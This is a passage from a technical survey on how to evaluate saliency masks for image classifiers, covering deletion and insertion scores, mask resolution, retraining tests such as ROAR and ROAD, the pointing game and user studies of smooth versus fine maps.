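If the classifier were half as confident at every step, the same ranking would score 0.13 on deletion and 0.32 on insertion. Deletion would look better and insertion worse, so scores for different networks are comparable only after dividing each by the original probability. The step size also limits the deletion score. With steps of 20%, a curve that starts at 0.90 cannot score below 0.09, even if removing 1% of the pixels reduces the probability to zero.

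Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because pixels restored onto a plain canvas form shapes of their own. An oval region, for example, might look like a balloon. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. They say deletion aims to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, which is also what an explanation artefact does.

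### Ranking a binary mask

A mask of zeros and ones doesn't specify which of its pixels to remove first. If it keeps 10% of a 224 by 224 picture, 5,018 pixels tie for first place and 45,158 tie for last.

When mask values tie, the order of removal affects the result. In the first seal example, where either face is enough, the deletion mask marks both faces, A and B. Removing A first gives scores of 9, 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the area under the curve is 3.125. Removing B first gives 9, 9, 0, 0 and 0, and an area of 3.375, although the mask is the same. With thousands of ties, the sorting routine determines the order, perhaps by working down the picture row by row.

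One remedy is to break ties at random several times and average the scores. Another is to add up masks of several sizes, so that a pixel in the 5%, 10% and 20% masks outranks one that appears only in the 20% mask. For a single binary mask, it may be simpler to skip the curves and report two probabilities, with only the region kept and with only the region removed.

Smooth masks have fewer ties, but the kernel determines much of the pixel ranking. Around a single TorchRay spot, mask values fall with distance from the centre, so the test removes the spot from the centre outwards, regardless of where in the spot the evidence lies.

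### Scores at different mask resolutions

I-GOS, which Qi and colleagues published in 2019, provides the clearest measurements of how smoothness affects the scores. It plays the deletion game with penalties for size and total variation, like the 2017 method, but replaces the gradient of the class output with an average:

(1/20)·Σ_s ∂f_c((s/20)·m)/∂m, for s = 1 to 20

The ordinary gradient describes only small changes to the current mask, so I-GOS averages it with gradients from weaker copies of the mask, down to one that removes almost everything. The fully blurred picture has close to the lowest possible class output, so the averaged direction points towards a known good value and is less likely to lead into a poor local solution. The penalties keep their ordinary gradients and stop the search from removing the whole picture. At each step, the method tries several step sizes and accepts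 one that lowers the objective enough. It needed 13 steps on average. At full resolution it took 6 seconds per picture, compared with 17 for the 2017 method. Qi and colleagues cannot prove that it converges.

They scored both methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with VGG19:

| Mask resolution | 2017 method, deletion | 2017 method, insertion | I-GOS, deletion | I-GOS, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
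| 224 × 224 | 0.0482 | 0.4158 | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| 112 × 112 | 0.0728 | 0.4377 | 0.0609 | 0.5153 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.1056 | 0.5335 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| 14 × 14 | 0.1753 | 0.5647 | 0.1213 | 0.6387 |

As the 2017 masks get coarser, their deletion score becomes more than three times worse, while their insertion score improves by about a third. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement to context, since a coarse mask restores a large, coherent piece of the picture at each step. To explain the deletion scores, Khorram and colleagues point out that destroying a few pixels can be enough to break a feature. A coarse mask has to remove a whole block to do the same.

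Qi and colleagues remove and restore whole grid cells, so changing the resolution changes the test as well as the mask. The table therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from better or worse masks. They warn that an insertion score a few points lower at high resolution doesn't necessarily mean a worse map.

Comparing methods at different resolutions can reverse their ranking. Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 map for VGG19 and scores 0.1527 on deletion and 0.5938 on insertion. The 2017 method at full resolution seems far better on deletion, but at 14 by 14 it is worse than Grad-CAM on both scores. A map's pixel count can also overstate its resolution. RISE assigns a value to every pixel, but it builds its map from 7 by 7 grids, and its deletion and insertion scores of 0.1082 and 0.5139 are close to those of the 2017 method at 28 by 28.

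The fill can affect the score more than the method does. With ResNet50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727 in its original paper but 0.564 when Qi and colleagues used a stronger blur. That difference is larger than the gap between I-GOS and the 2017 method at any resolution. The weaker blur sometimes left enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise, which raises the insertion score of every ranking. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* therefore recommends checking that the fully blurred picture has a probability close to 0.

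### Low deletion with low insertion

Qi and colleagues treat a low deletion score together with a low insertion score as a sign of an adversarial mask. Such a mask can destroy the prediction by changing irrelevant parts of the picture, but showing those parts alone doesn't restore it. In one example from Khorram and colleagues, revealing the top 6% of pixels in the I-GOS ranking gave a confidence of only 1.4%. However, a blurry map that includes a lot of background can still get a good insertion score.

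However, a faithful mask can produce the same pair of scores. In the second version of the seal example, the score is 9 only when both faces are visible. The ranking A, C, D, B puts A first, and A is real evidence. This ranking has the best possible deletion result because removing A drops the score to 0, but the worst possible insertion result because the score stays at 0 until B appears last.

Something similar may have happened in a photograph of a daddy longlegs. I-GOS normally adds random noise to the picture during the search, and with this noise the mask covered the animal's legs completely. Without the noise, the mask scored worse on insertion, and Qi and colleagues suggest that it may only have broken each leg. A broken leg is incomplete evidence, whereas the marks in the sky from 2017 were not evidence at all, and the two scores are not enough to distinguish these cases. Repeating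 the deletion test with another fill would help, because grey should still break a leg as blur does, while a delicate pattern will probably no longer lower the classifier's score.

Khorram and colleagues provide further support for the insertion score. They altered photographs so that VGG19 labelled them "Persian cat", and the insertion curves rose only after almost all the pixels had been restored. This shows that the score responds to adversarial pictures, in which the misleading pattern usually covers the whole image. The result is weaker evidence about how the score responds to adversarial masks on ordinary pictures.

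### Optimising both scores with iGOS++

iGOS++ searches for a deletion mask m₁ and an insertion mask m₂, both with low values at important pixels. It minimises

f_c(m₁) − f_c(1 − m₂) + f_c(m₁·m₂) − f_c(1 − m₁·m₂) + penalties

The first two terms optimize each mask for its own task, and the next two require their product to do well at both. The product is 0 wherever either mask is 0, so the final mask marks every area that either one marks. The penalties for size and roughness apply only to the product. Khorram and colleagues tried adding an insertion term to a single I-GOS mask, but at a resolution of 28 by 28 this made both scores worse.

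On ResNet50, with 5,000 pictures, the results were:

| Method | 224 × 224, deletion | 224 × 224, insertion | 28 × 28, deletion | 28 × 28, insertion | 7 × 7, deletion | 7 × 7, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.0468 | 0.4962 | 0.1151 | 0.5559 | 0.2259 | 0.6003 |
| I-GOS | 0.0420 | 0.5846 | 0.1059 | 0.5986 | 0.1607 | 0.6632 |
| iGOS++ | 0.0328 | 0.7261 | 0.0929 | 0.7284 | 0.1810 | 0.7332 |

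From the coarsest masks to the finest, the insertion score falls by 0.104 for the 2017 method but by only 0.007 for iGOS++. Fine masks can therefore score almost as well on insertion as coarse ones. The earlier fine masks must score low largely because the search that produced them was not designed to preserve the prediction. This supports the interpretation by Qi and colleagues, but incomplete masks would explain the low scores just as well as artefacts would.

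Khorram and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. At full resolution, dropping bilateral total variation improved deletion from 0.0328 to 0.0245 but lowered insertion from 0.7261 to 0.6742, the same trade-off that smoothness causes elsewhere. (This compares the penalty with no penalty, not with ordinary total variation.) Insertion fell further with other changes, to 0.5943 without the added noise and to 0.5695 with a fixed step size, which is below I-GOS. Much of the improvement therefore depends on how well the search runs, not only on its objective.

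The scores are also biased towards iGOS++ because, unlike RISE and Grad-CAM, it optimises nearly the same quantities that the tests measure, with the same kind of blurred fill. A high score is good evidence that the optimisation worked, but a test with a fill that the optimisation never used would be better evidence of faithfulness.

### The deletion scores of FGVis

Wagner and colleagues report these deletion scores for FGVis, their unsmoothed mask method, and take the other methods' results from the RISE paper:

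| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 |
| FGVis | 0.0644 | 0.0636 |

"Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks" attributes FGVis's improvement over RISE in the deletion test to fine detail. Fine detail probably does help, since a fine mask can break a feature by removing less of the image, but this improves the deletion score whether or not the mask is a better explanation. On ResNet50, raising the resolution of the 2017 method from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 improves its deletion score by 0.068. FGVis improves on RISE by only 0.043, so resolution alone could account for the difference.

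The deletion test also matches what FGVis optimises. For this experiment, Wagner and colleagues used the same average-colour fill as the test and lowered the size penalty until the class probability fell below 2% of its original value. None of the other methods in the table searches for a region to delete.

Artefacts may contribute to FGVis's advantage, but probably not the faintest ones, because the deletion test uses only the ranking of pixels and replaces each pixel completely, which removes any pattern that depends on exact mask values. But scattered grey pixels add many small edges, and the FGVis defence applies during the search, not during the test. Wagner and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion score alone. An insertion score would show whether the highlighted pixels also support the class, and averaging the FGVis map over RISE-sized cells would show how much of its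 advantage comes from resolution.

### Retraining the classifier

Grey dots, black squares and half-blurred animals are rare in training data. When the probability falls after an edit, the cause may be lost evidence or simply an unfamiliar kind of picture. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to separate the two with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

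1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked pixels from each picture.
3. Train a new network on the edited training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test pictures.

The new network is trained on images that contain the fill, so a fall in accuracy should mean the removed pixels held information about the class. On artificial data where the informative features were known, accuracy stayed level until the removal reached them. The paper trains five networks for every method and removal level, so the test takes a lot of computation.

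ROAR's result also depends on what the retrained network learns to use, which may differ from what the original network used. If the original network recognises a bird by its beak and the retrained one learns to use the feet, removing the beak will barely lower the accuracy, even though the map was right about the original network. When several parts of the image carry exactly the same information, the accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

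A constant fill causes another problem, because the new network can detect where the holes are. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right. If a map correctly marks the object, the hole appears on the same side, and the new network can use the hole's position to classify the image. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the correct map a poor score.

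They express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the edited picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a new network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add once the edited picture is known. With a constant fill, the holes are visible in the edited picture, so the third term is close to 0 and offsets almost none of the second.

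The effect can be large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full pictures.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the direct neighbours average 120 and the diagonal ones 150, the new value before noise is (2/3) × 120 + (1/3) × 150 = 130. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values at once.

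Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was −0.01 when they filled the removed pixels with a constant and 0.61 when they used the new fill. The new fill also made retraining mostly unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

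ROAD is poorly suited to comparing smooth masks with fine ones because it fills in removed pixels by interpolating from their neighbours. This recovers most of the information lost when scattered pixels are removed, but it cannot restore the whole patches that a smooth mask removes.

### The advantage of blurry maps

In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better than its own detailed maps. The paper's tentative explanation was that those two methods produce smoother maps. Smoothing the detailed maps made their results similar to those of the other two.

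Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this suspicion more widely, and a version of their paper appeared at a workshop in 2026. They first compared two rankings that contain no information about any classifier. One removes random pixels and the other removes a random rectangle of the same area. These are the retrained networks' accuracies on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs:

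| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Lower accuracy is better in ROAR, so the rectangle looks like a much better explanation. Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of them, and taking the largest value improved it in 74. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so its less visible fill did not remove the advantage. Some of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, which is already smooth, were inconclusive.

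Song and colleagues argue that these improvements cannot reflect new information about the classifier, because the blur has no access to the classifier. They also construct a case where an explanation loses such information and its score improves. Suppose the label equals the first pixel of a two-pixel picture, and an explanation marks whichever pixel the classifier is said to use. Replacing this explanation with a map that always marks the first pixel gives a better ROAR result, although the new map is the same for every classifier.

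The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that every improvement is spurious. Averaging a noisy map can recover a patch of evidence and so improve the ranking without adding information. The random rectangles are stronger evidence because they contain nothing to recover.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a new network for each explanation. It fine-tunes one copy of the classifier on pictures with parts removed at random, so the training masks carry no information about the class. The test then removes only a random fraction of the highlighted pixels, and never more than the maximum removed in training. For example, if a picture has 10,000 pixels and the training limit is 10%, the test can remove at most 1,000 pixels. If the test normally removes half of the highlighted region and that region has 4,000 pixels, it therefore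 removes 1,000 instead of 2,000.

To check the test, they needed explanations whose correct order was known. They took an existing map and added increasing amounts of random noise, from none to 100%, so the noisier versions should rank lower. The table gives the rank correlation between the test's ranking and the correct order for Grad-CAM maps on a ResNet, with signs adjusted so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

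| Test, removing highlighted pixels | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full removal, original network | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, original network | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, the noisier maps mostly scored better on the two older tests. With the original network, this is probably because noise scatters the removed pixels, which disturbs the network more than removing a clean patch does. For ROAR, Zheng and colleagues point to information leaking through the masks and to possible training problems. A smooth Grad-CAM patch may reveal the class by its shape, and noise would hide it. This bias works against smooth maps, while Song and colleagues measured a bias in favour of them, so it isn't safe to correct a ROAR result by assuming that ROAR always overrates smoothness.

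Removing the least important pixels first and keeping the highlighted ones gave the correct order in all four tests on both datasets. This fits the view in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations* that the insertion score matters more than the deletion score.

F-Fidelity can also suggest how large an explanation should be. Zheng and colleagues prove that its score rises as the tested region grows to include all of the most influential pixels, and falls once the region is much larger. The proof relies on idealised assumptions, including that the map ranks the pixels correctly.

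The F-Fidelity experiments don't settle whether the test is fair to both smooth and fine masks, because they compare each map only with noisy versions of itself. Removing a random fraction of a smooth region can also turn it into speckle, and a copy trained on speckle may still be able to classify the image. The copy also differs from the original network, though less than one trained from scratch would. The calibration layer that Sridhar and colleagues proposed in 2026 has the same drawback.

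Zheng and colleagues also ran F-Fidelity on a vision transformer. The objection about unfamiliar pictures is weaker for transformers that can leave out tokens, because Jain and colleagues found that missing tokens caused much less bias than blacked-out pixels. But removing tokens limits the test's resolution to the size of a patch. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 picture has a 14 by 14 grid, and finer detail in a mask does not affect the score.

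### A procedure for comparing masks

The following procedure controls for the main effects of smoothness:

1. **Fix the ranking.** State how the mask becomes a ranking and break ties at random. For a binary mask, report the probability with only the region kept and with only the region removed.
2. **Match the resolution.** Average every map over the same grid, such as 28 by 28 cells, and remove or restore whole cells. For a transformer, use its patches. Compare fine maps with each other at full resolution as well, since the grid hides their detail.
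3. **Report deletion and insertion together.** Use the same step size for every method and divide both scores by the original probability.
4. **Use two fills.** Run both tests with the average colour and with a strong blur, and check that the completely filled picture has a probability close to 0. At least one fill should be new to the mask search. If a low deletion score appears only with the fill used in the search, suspect an artefact.
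5. **Move the mask.** Score each mask again after shifting it to random positions in the same picture. The shape and smoothness stay the same, so a mask in the right place should do clearly better than its shifted copies.
6. **Repeat the comparison on a fine-tuned copy.** Train it on both random pixels and random blocks, so that neither fine nor smooth masks are unfamiliar to it. If the methods change places, report both orders and don't name a winner.

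## Whether smooth masks locate objects and help people

Many papers also compare a mask with the region people marked as the object, usually with a test called the pointing game. For each class present in a picture, a method produces a map, and the test counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on an object of that class. The score is the percentage of hits. TorchRay's version also counts a point within 15 pixels of the object as a hit.

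In 2019, Fong and colleagues ran the pointing game on 4,952 pictures from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and on about 50,000 from COCO, which has smaller objects. Their baseline was to always point at the centre of the picture.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
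| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Smooth masks | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Smooth masks beat Grad-CAM in only one of the four columns, although the gaps are small. VOC is an easy test because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. On VOC's difficult pictures, where the class covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is present, the centre baseline drops to 42.4. With ResNet50, smooth masks score 78.7 on these pictures, compared with 82.3 for Grad-CAM.

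### A second round of smoothing

Pixels in a nearly binary mask tie for the highest value, so Fong and colleagues summed masks of four sizes, from 2.5% to 20% of the picture on VOC and from 1.8% to 10% on COCO. If the four masks are nested, all the pixels in the smallest one still tie, and a 2.5% mask of a 224 by 224 picture has about 1,250 pixels. Fong and colleagues therefore blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 9% of the picture's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for a picture of that size.

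Smoothing thus affects the score twice, once when the search builds the masks and again when the blur picks the point. Suppose a row of the summed map is 0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, where the highest point is the isolated 3. A blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ lowers the 3 to 1.5 but leaves the middle of the patch of 2s at 2, so the point moves to the patch. This helps if the isolated peak was noise and the patch is the object. On a ring-shaped object, the same blur could move the point into the hole. The 2019 paper gives no scores without the final blur, so the blur's contribution is unknown.

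Experiments on other maps suggest that smoothing could have a considerable effect on localisation scores. They used a grid version of the pointing game, described in *Greedy PIG* (2023), in which four pictures of different classes form a 2 by 2 grid and the map for one class should concentrate in that class's quadrant. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) blurred finished gradient-based maps and found that this could raise their grid scores significantly, especially for networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. The blur did not help one kind of map on ResNet18.

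The follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), reports the same improvement. But in a control setting where only one cell can influence the class output, blurring lowered the scores somewhat because attributions leaked into neighbouring cells. The control is the better test of faithfulness because any attribution outside that cell is wrong, whereas in the ordinary grid the network sees all four pictures and may use more than one.

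The 2017 masks did worse at pointing. On about 20,000 COCO pictures, they scored 37.5, compared with 41.1 for Grad-CAM and 27.9 for the centre baseline. On the difficult pictures, the masks and Grad-CAM both scored 30.6. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the masks to do well, because the deletion game is a search for a minimal part or a misleading correlation, and neither has to be at the object's most obvious point. But sliding a soft-edged blurred disc across the picture scored 45.4, so they concluded that blur was a sound choice and that their own search was performing poorly. The 2019 masks beat the centre baseline by about 24 and 29 points, compared with about 10 for the 2017 masks, but they also used different networks and the extra blur.

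### Measures of overlap

A single point ignores the rest of the mask. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the whole mask M with the object's region S, while precision asks only how much of the mask lies on the object:

IoU = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ S|

precision = |M ∩ S| / |M|

Suppose a dog covers 10,000 pixels and a mask marks 2,000, of which 1,500 are on the dog's face. The mask's precision is 0.75, but its IoU is only 1,500/10,500, or 0.14. A preservation mask is supposed to mark only the part that mattered to the classifier, and IoU penalises it for doing so. Precision does not, but it depends on the mask's size. If the object fills 10% of the picture, a mask that covers 20% cannot have a precision above 0.5.

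To compare a soft map with a box around the object, researchers first have to turn the map into a box, and how they do this can change how the methods rank. Fong and Vedaldi did this comparison for about 50,000 ImageNet pictures and counted an error whenever the IoU of the two boxes was below 0.5. When they kept the parts of the map above a fixed fraction of its maximum, their masks had the lowest error, at 44.0%, against 46.0% for the plain gradient. When they set the cut-off at a multiple of the map's average instead, the gradient had a lower error than the masks, at 41.7% against 43.2%.

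Byra and Skibbe generate masks with a coordinate network. They chose precision as their metric because the pointing game gives no credit to a mask that falls just outside the object. They also report a hit rate, the share of masks with precision above 0.5, shown here in brackets.

| Method | ImageNet, outlines | VOC, boxes |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.36 (0.28) | 0.39 (0.37) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 (0.60) | 0.38 (0.37) |
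| Extremal perturbation | 0.63 (0.71) | 0.46 (0.47) |
| Coordinate network | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.44 (0.44) |

The coordinate network is ahead on 752 ImageNet pictures with detailed outlines and slightly behind on 2,230 difficult VOC pictures, though the VOC difference is not statistically significant. The two smooth methods can be compared more fairly with each other than with RISE and Grad-CAM, because Byra and Skibbe used hand-picked cut-offs to turn the RISE and Grad-CAM maps into masks. Those masks may have covered more of the picture, which would lower their precision.

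The VOC column uses rectangles, which can hide differences between masks. If one mask lies entirely on a dog and another lies 60% on the dog and 40% on the grass between its legs, their precisions are 1.0 and 0.6 against the dog's outline, but both are 1.0 against a box around the dog. A box contains the whole object, so using one cannot lower a mask's precision, and boxes therefore cannot explain why the VOC scores are lower overall. The small objects in the difficult pictures are a more likely cause, and the classifier was also different.

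*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) avoids this problem by using pixel-accurate outlines, but its measures still rank methods differently. On ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, KernelSHAP, which gives one value to each of 80 superpixels, had the best pointing score at 0.965, compared with 0.873 for Grad-CAM. For the share of the whole map that lies on the object, however, KernelSHAP scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM 0.664. The pointing rule itself probably favors coarse maps, because the roughly 630 pixels in the top superpixel all tie for the maximum and the rule counts a hit if any of them lies on the object.

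### Why finding the object does not explain the decision

All these scores can measure a mask's faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object. When it relies on the background, a faithful mask scores lower than one that wrongly marks the object. For example, marking the spoon in Fong and Vedaldi's "chocolate sauce" picture would count as a miss if the annotators had outlined only the sauce.

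Byra and Skibbe found a similar case by repeatedly generating a new mask that avoided the earlier ones. For one picture of a boat, some masks marked parts of the boat, but others marked the water and the sky. Across the ImageNet pictures, average precision fell from 0.68 for the first mask to 0.42 for the second and 0.30 for the third. Part of this drop comes from the procedure, because later masks must avoid any part of the object that the first mask covered. These precision scores also don't measure how faithful each mask is.

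A map can also locate objects without containing any information about the classifier. The centre baseline is right on 70% of VOC cases without using the classifier or the picture. A salient-object detector, a separate network trained to outline whatever stands out in a photograph, could do far better and would draw the same outline for every classifier. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, is a less obvious example. People find its maps readable, but *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) cites earlier research showing that it partly reconstructs the input picture. In that paper's pointing game, it still scored 77.2 on VOC with ResNet50, compared with 72.3 for the plain gradient.

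Methods that point to objects accurately don't reliably do well on removal tests. In *Playing the Network Backward*, Grad-CAM's highest point on ResNet-50 was on the object far more often than the gradient's (0.873 against 0.556). But Grad-CAM scored slightly worse than the gradient on one pixel-removal test and clearly better on another.

A good localisation score is therefore evidence of legibility, since a viewer can tell which object the mask marks. It is evidence of faithfulness only when the experimenter knows from the classifier's design which pixels it can use, as in the control version of the grid game.

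### Decisions made with a smooth mask

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether extremal perturbation masks help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Participants saw a picture, ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was correct. Most also saw one visual aid:

- a Grad-CAM heat map
- a smooth map, made by adding and blurring extremal masks of four sizes as in the pointing game
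- a map from a salient-object detector that knew nothing about ResNet-34
- the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label

The main results come from 320 lay participants. About half judged ImageNet pictures, and the others judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. Each participant used the same aid throughout and answered 30 scored questions after five practice ones. A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial examples. These are the average percentages of correct decisions:

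| Aid | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Smooth masks | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, so a map of the classifier's evidence was no more useful than an outline of the most conspicuous object. On the dogs, people with smooth masks did significantly worse than people with no visual aid. (Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67% in either test.)

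Nguyen and colleagues suggest a reason for the poor results on adversarial dog pictures. The heat maps often marked a broad part of the dog's body without isolating a feature that distinguishes the breed, and people with a visual aid tended to accept the wrong label. A mask over a dog's head shows only that the network used the dog to classify the image.

The results look better for ordinary ImageNet pictures, when each kind is weighted by how often it occurs. The classifier alone, accepting its own label above a fixed confidence, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those with maps up to 88.8%. But the salient-object map also helped, so people may have improved without learning how the classifier works.

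Localisation scores were poor predictors of which maps would help people. For smooth masks, neither pointing nor the two overlap measures had more than a negligible correlation with people's accuracy. The highest correlation for any map was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. As few as two people judged each combination of picture and aid, so the accuracy for a single picture is very noisy and the real correlations may be somewhat stronger.

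The study cannot show whether smoothness helped or hurt, because it included no fine maps for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tried three finer methods in a pilot, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. This is some evidence that smoother maps are easier to read, but it concerns noisy gradient maps rather than fine masks such as FGVis.

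### Comparisons of coarse and fine maps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but many found no effect or harm. The person's task mattered more than the method that produced the map. Maps helped most when people had to judge the classifier and the classifier was wrong, particularly when it relied on the wrong part of the picture. They rarely helped people classify pictures themselves. A smooth mask should suit the task of judging a classifier that wrongly relies on a large area of background, but it could miss a small printed letter on an X-ray.

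Only two of the reviewed studies varied how the map looked. One of them, *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024), compared finer with broader maps. Sixteen doctors looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays, aided by the classifier's advice and a Grad-CAM map. The map came from either the classifier's last convolutional layer, which gives broad areas, or the layer before it, which gives more focused ones. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the finer maps. The difference was 7 points for doctors with more than five years' experience and about 1 point for the others. It was largest, at 13 points, when the classifier reported a fracture.

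In one X-ray, the finer map marked a telltale bend at the front of a vertebra, while the broad map mostly marked an unfractured part of the bone. A smooth mask could lose this kind of detail. But the study's design makes the overall result uncertain. Nine X-rays came with finer maps and the other nine with broader ones, so some of the difference may come from the X-rays themselves. The doctors rated the two sets as similarly complex, which only partly rules this out. The analysis also enlarged the sample by resampling the 16 doctors' results, which may make the differences look more certain than they are. Maps from two layers can also differ in what they show as well as in how finely they show it.

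Other studies measure agreement or preference instead of performance. Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps*, compared several kinds of map for spinal fractures. Maps from a generative method overlapped most with the areas clinicians had outlined, which is a test of localisation. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that its faithfulness measure matched people's rankings of methods much more closely than older measures did. Faithful maps can therefore also be convincing, but a preference for a map doesn't show that it improves anyone's decisions.

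The 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues comes closest to asking whether people like smoothness. The participants, all graduate students with experience in computer vision, rated gradient maps from 1 to 5 for three separately trained networks:

| Network | Sufficient information | Trust in the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarially trained, with a blurring filter | 3.33 | 3.14 |

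When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the last one easiest to understand. But most of the increase in ratings came from adversarial training, and the filter added only 0.06 to trust. Some participants praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which is again a judgement about location.

No user study up to 2026 seems to have varied only the smoothness of a mask. Extremal perturbation would make such a study fairly easy. Researchers could use it to explain one classifier's decisions on one set of pictures, keeping the fill and mask area the same and changing only the kernel width. To avoid the weakness in the X-ray study, they should show every picture at every width, with different people seeing each width. The pictures should also include plenty of wrong predictions, some caused by the background and some by a small detail, because a wide kernel may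 make background errors easier to notice and small-detail errors harder.

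## Checking that a mask is repeatable and not one of many

In most of the user studies, people saw one map per picture, made with one set of settings. Another blur width or starting point might have produced a different map, which no one can tell from a single mask. Before relying on a mask, it is worth checking how much of it stays the same after changing the settings, scrambling the classifier's weights and restarting the search.

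### Changing the settings

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how sensitive seven attribution methods are to choices that users often make arbitrarily. Two of the seven, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the picture, have no such settings, and a third was Integrated Gradients. For the other four, the main settings they varied were:

| Method | Setting | Values |
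|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | 50 to 800 |
| Sliding grey patch | Side of the patch | 5 to 53 pixels |
| LIME | Random seed, samples, superpixels | 5 seeds, 500 or 1,000 samples, 50 or 150 superpixels |
| 2017 masks | Blur radius | 5, 10 and 30 |
| 2017 masks | Search steps | 10, 150, 300 and 450 |
| 2017 masks | Random seed | 5 seeds |

They used 1,735 ImageNet pictures that four networks all classified correctly: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each. To compare two maps, they calculated the rank correlation of the pixel values, the correlation between the maps' edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. All three measures equal 1 for identical maps.

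The 2017 masks changed with every setting. A stronger blur made them sparser and noisier on the ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more compact on the adversarially trained version. The number of steps mattered because the search on the ordinary network often failed to settle. For one photograph of a studio couch, the mask was clean at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449. The default search stops at step 300, within a noisy stretch. On the adversarially trained network, the mask for the same photograph settled within about 10 steps.

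Bansal and colleagues give the results for different seeds in their *Supplementary materials*. The ± values are the average standard deviation across runs on the same picture.

| Classifier | SSIM between runs | Localisation error | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
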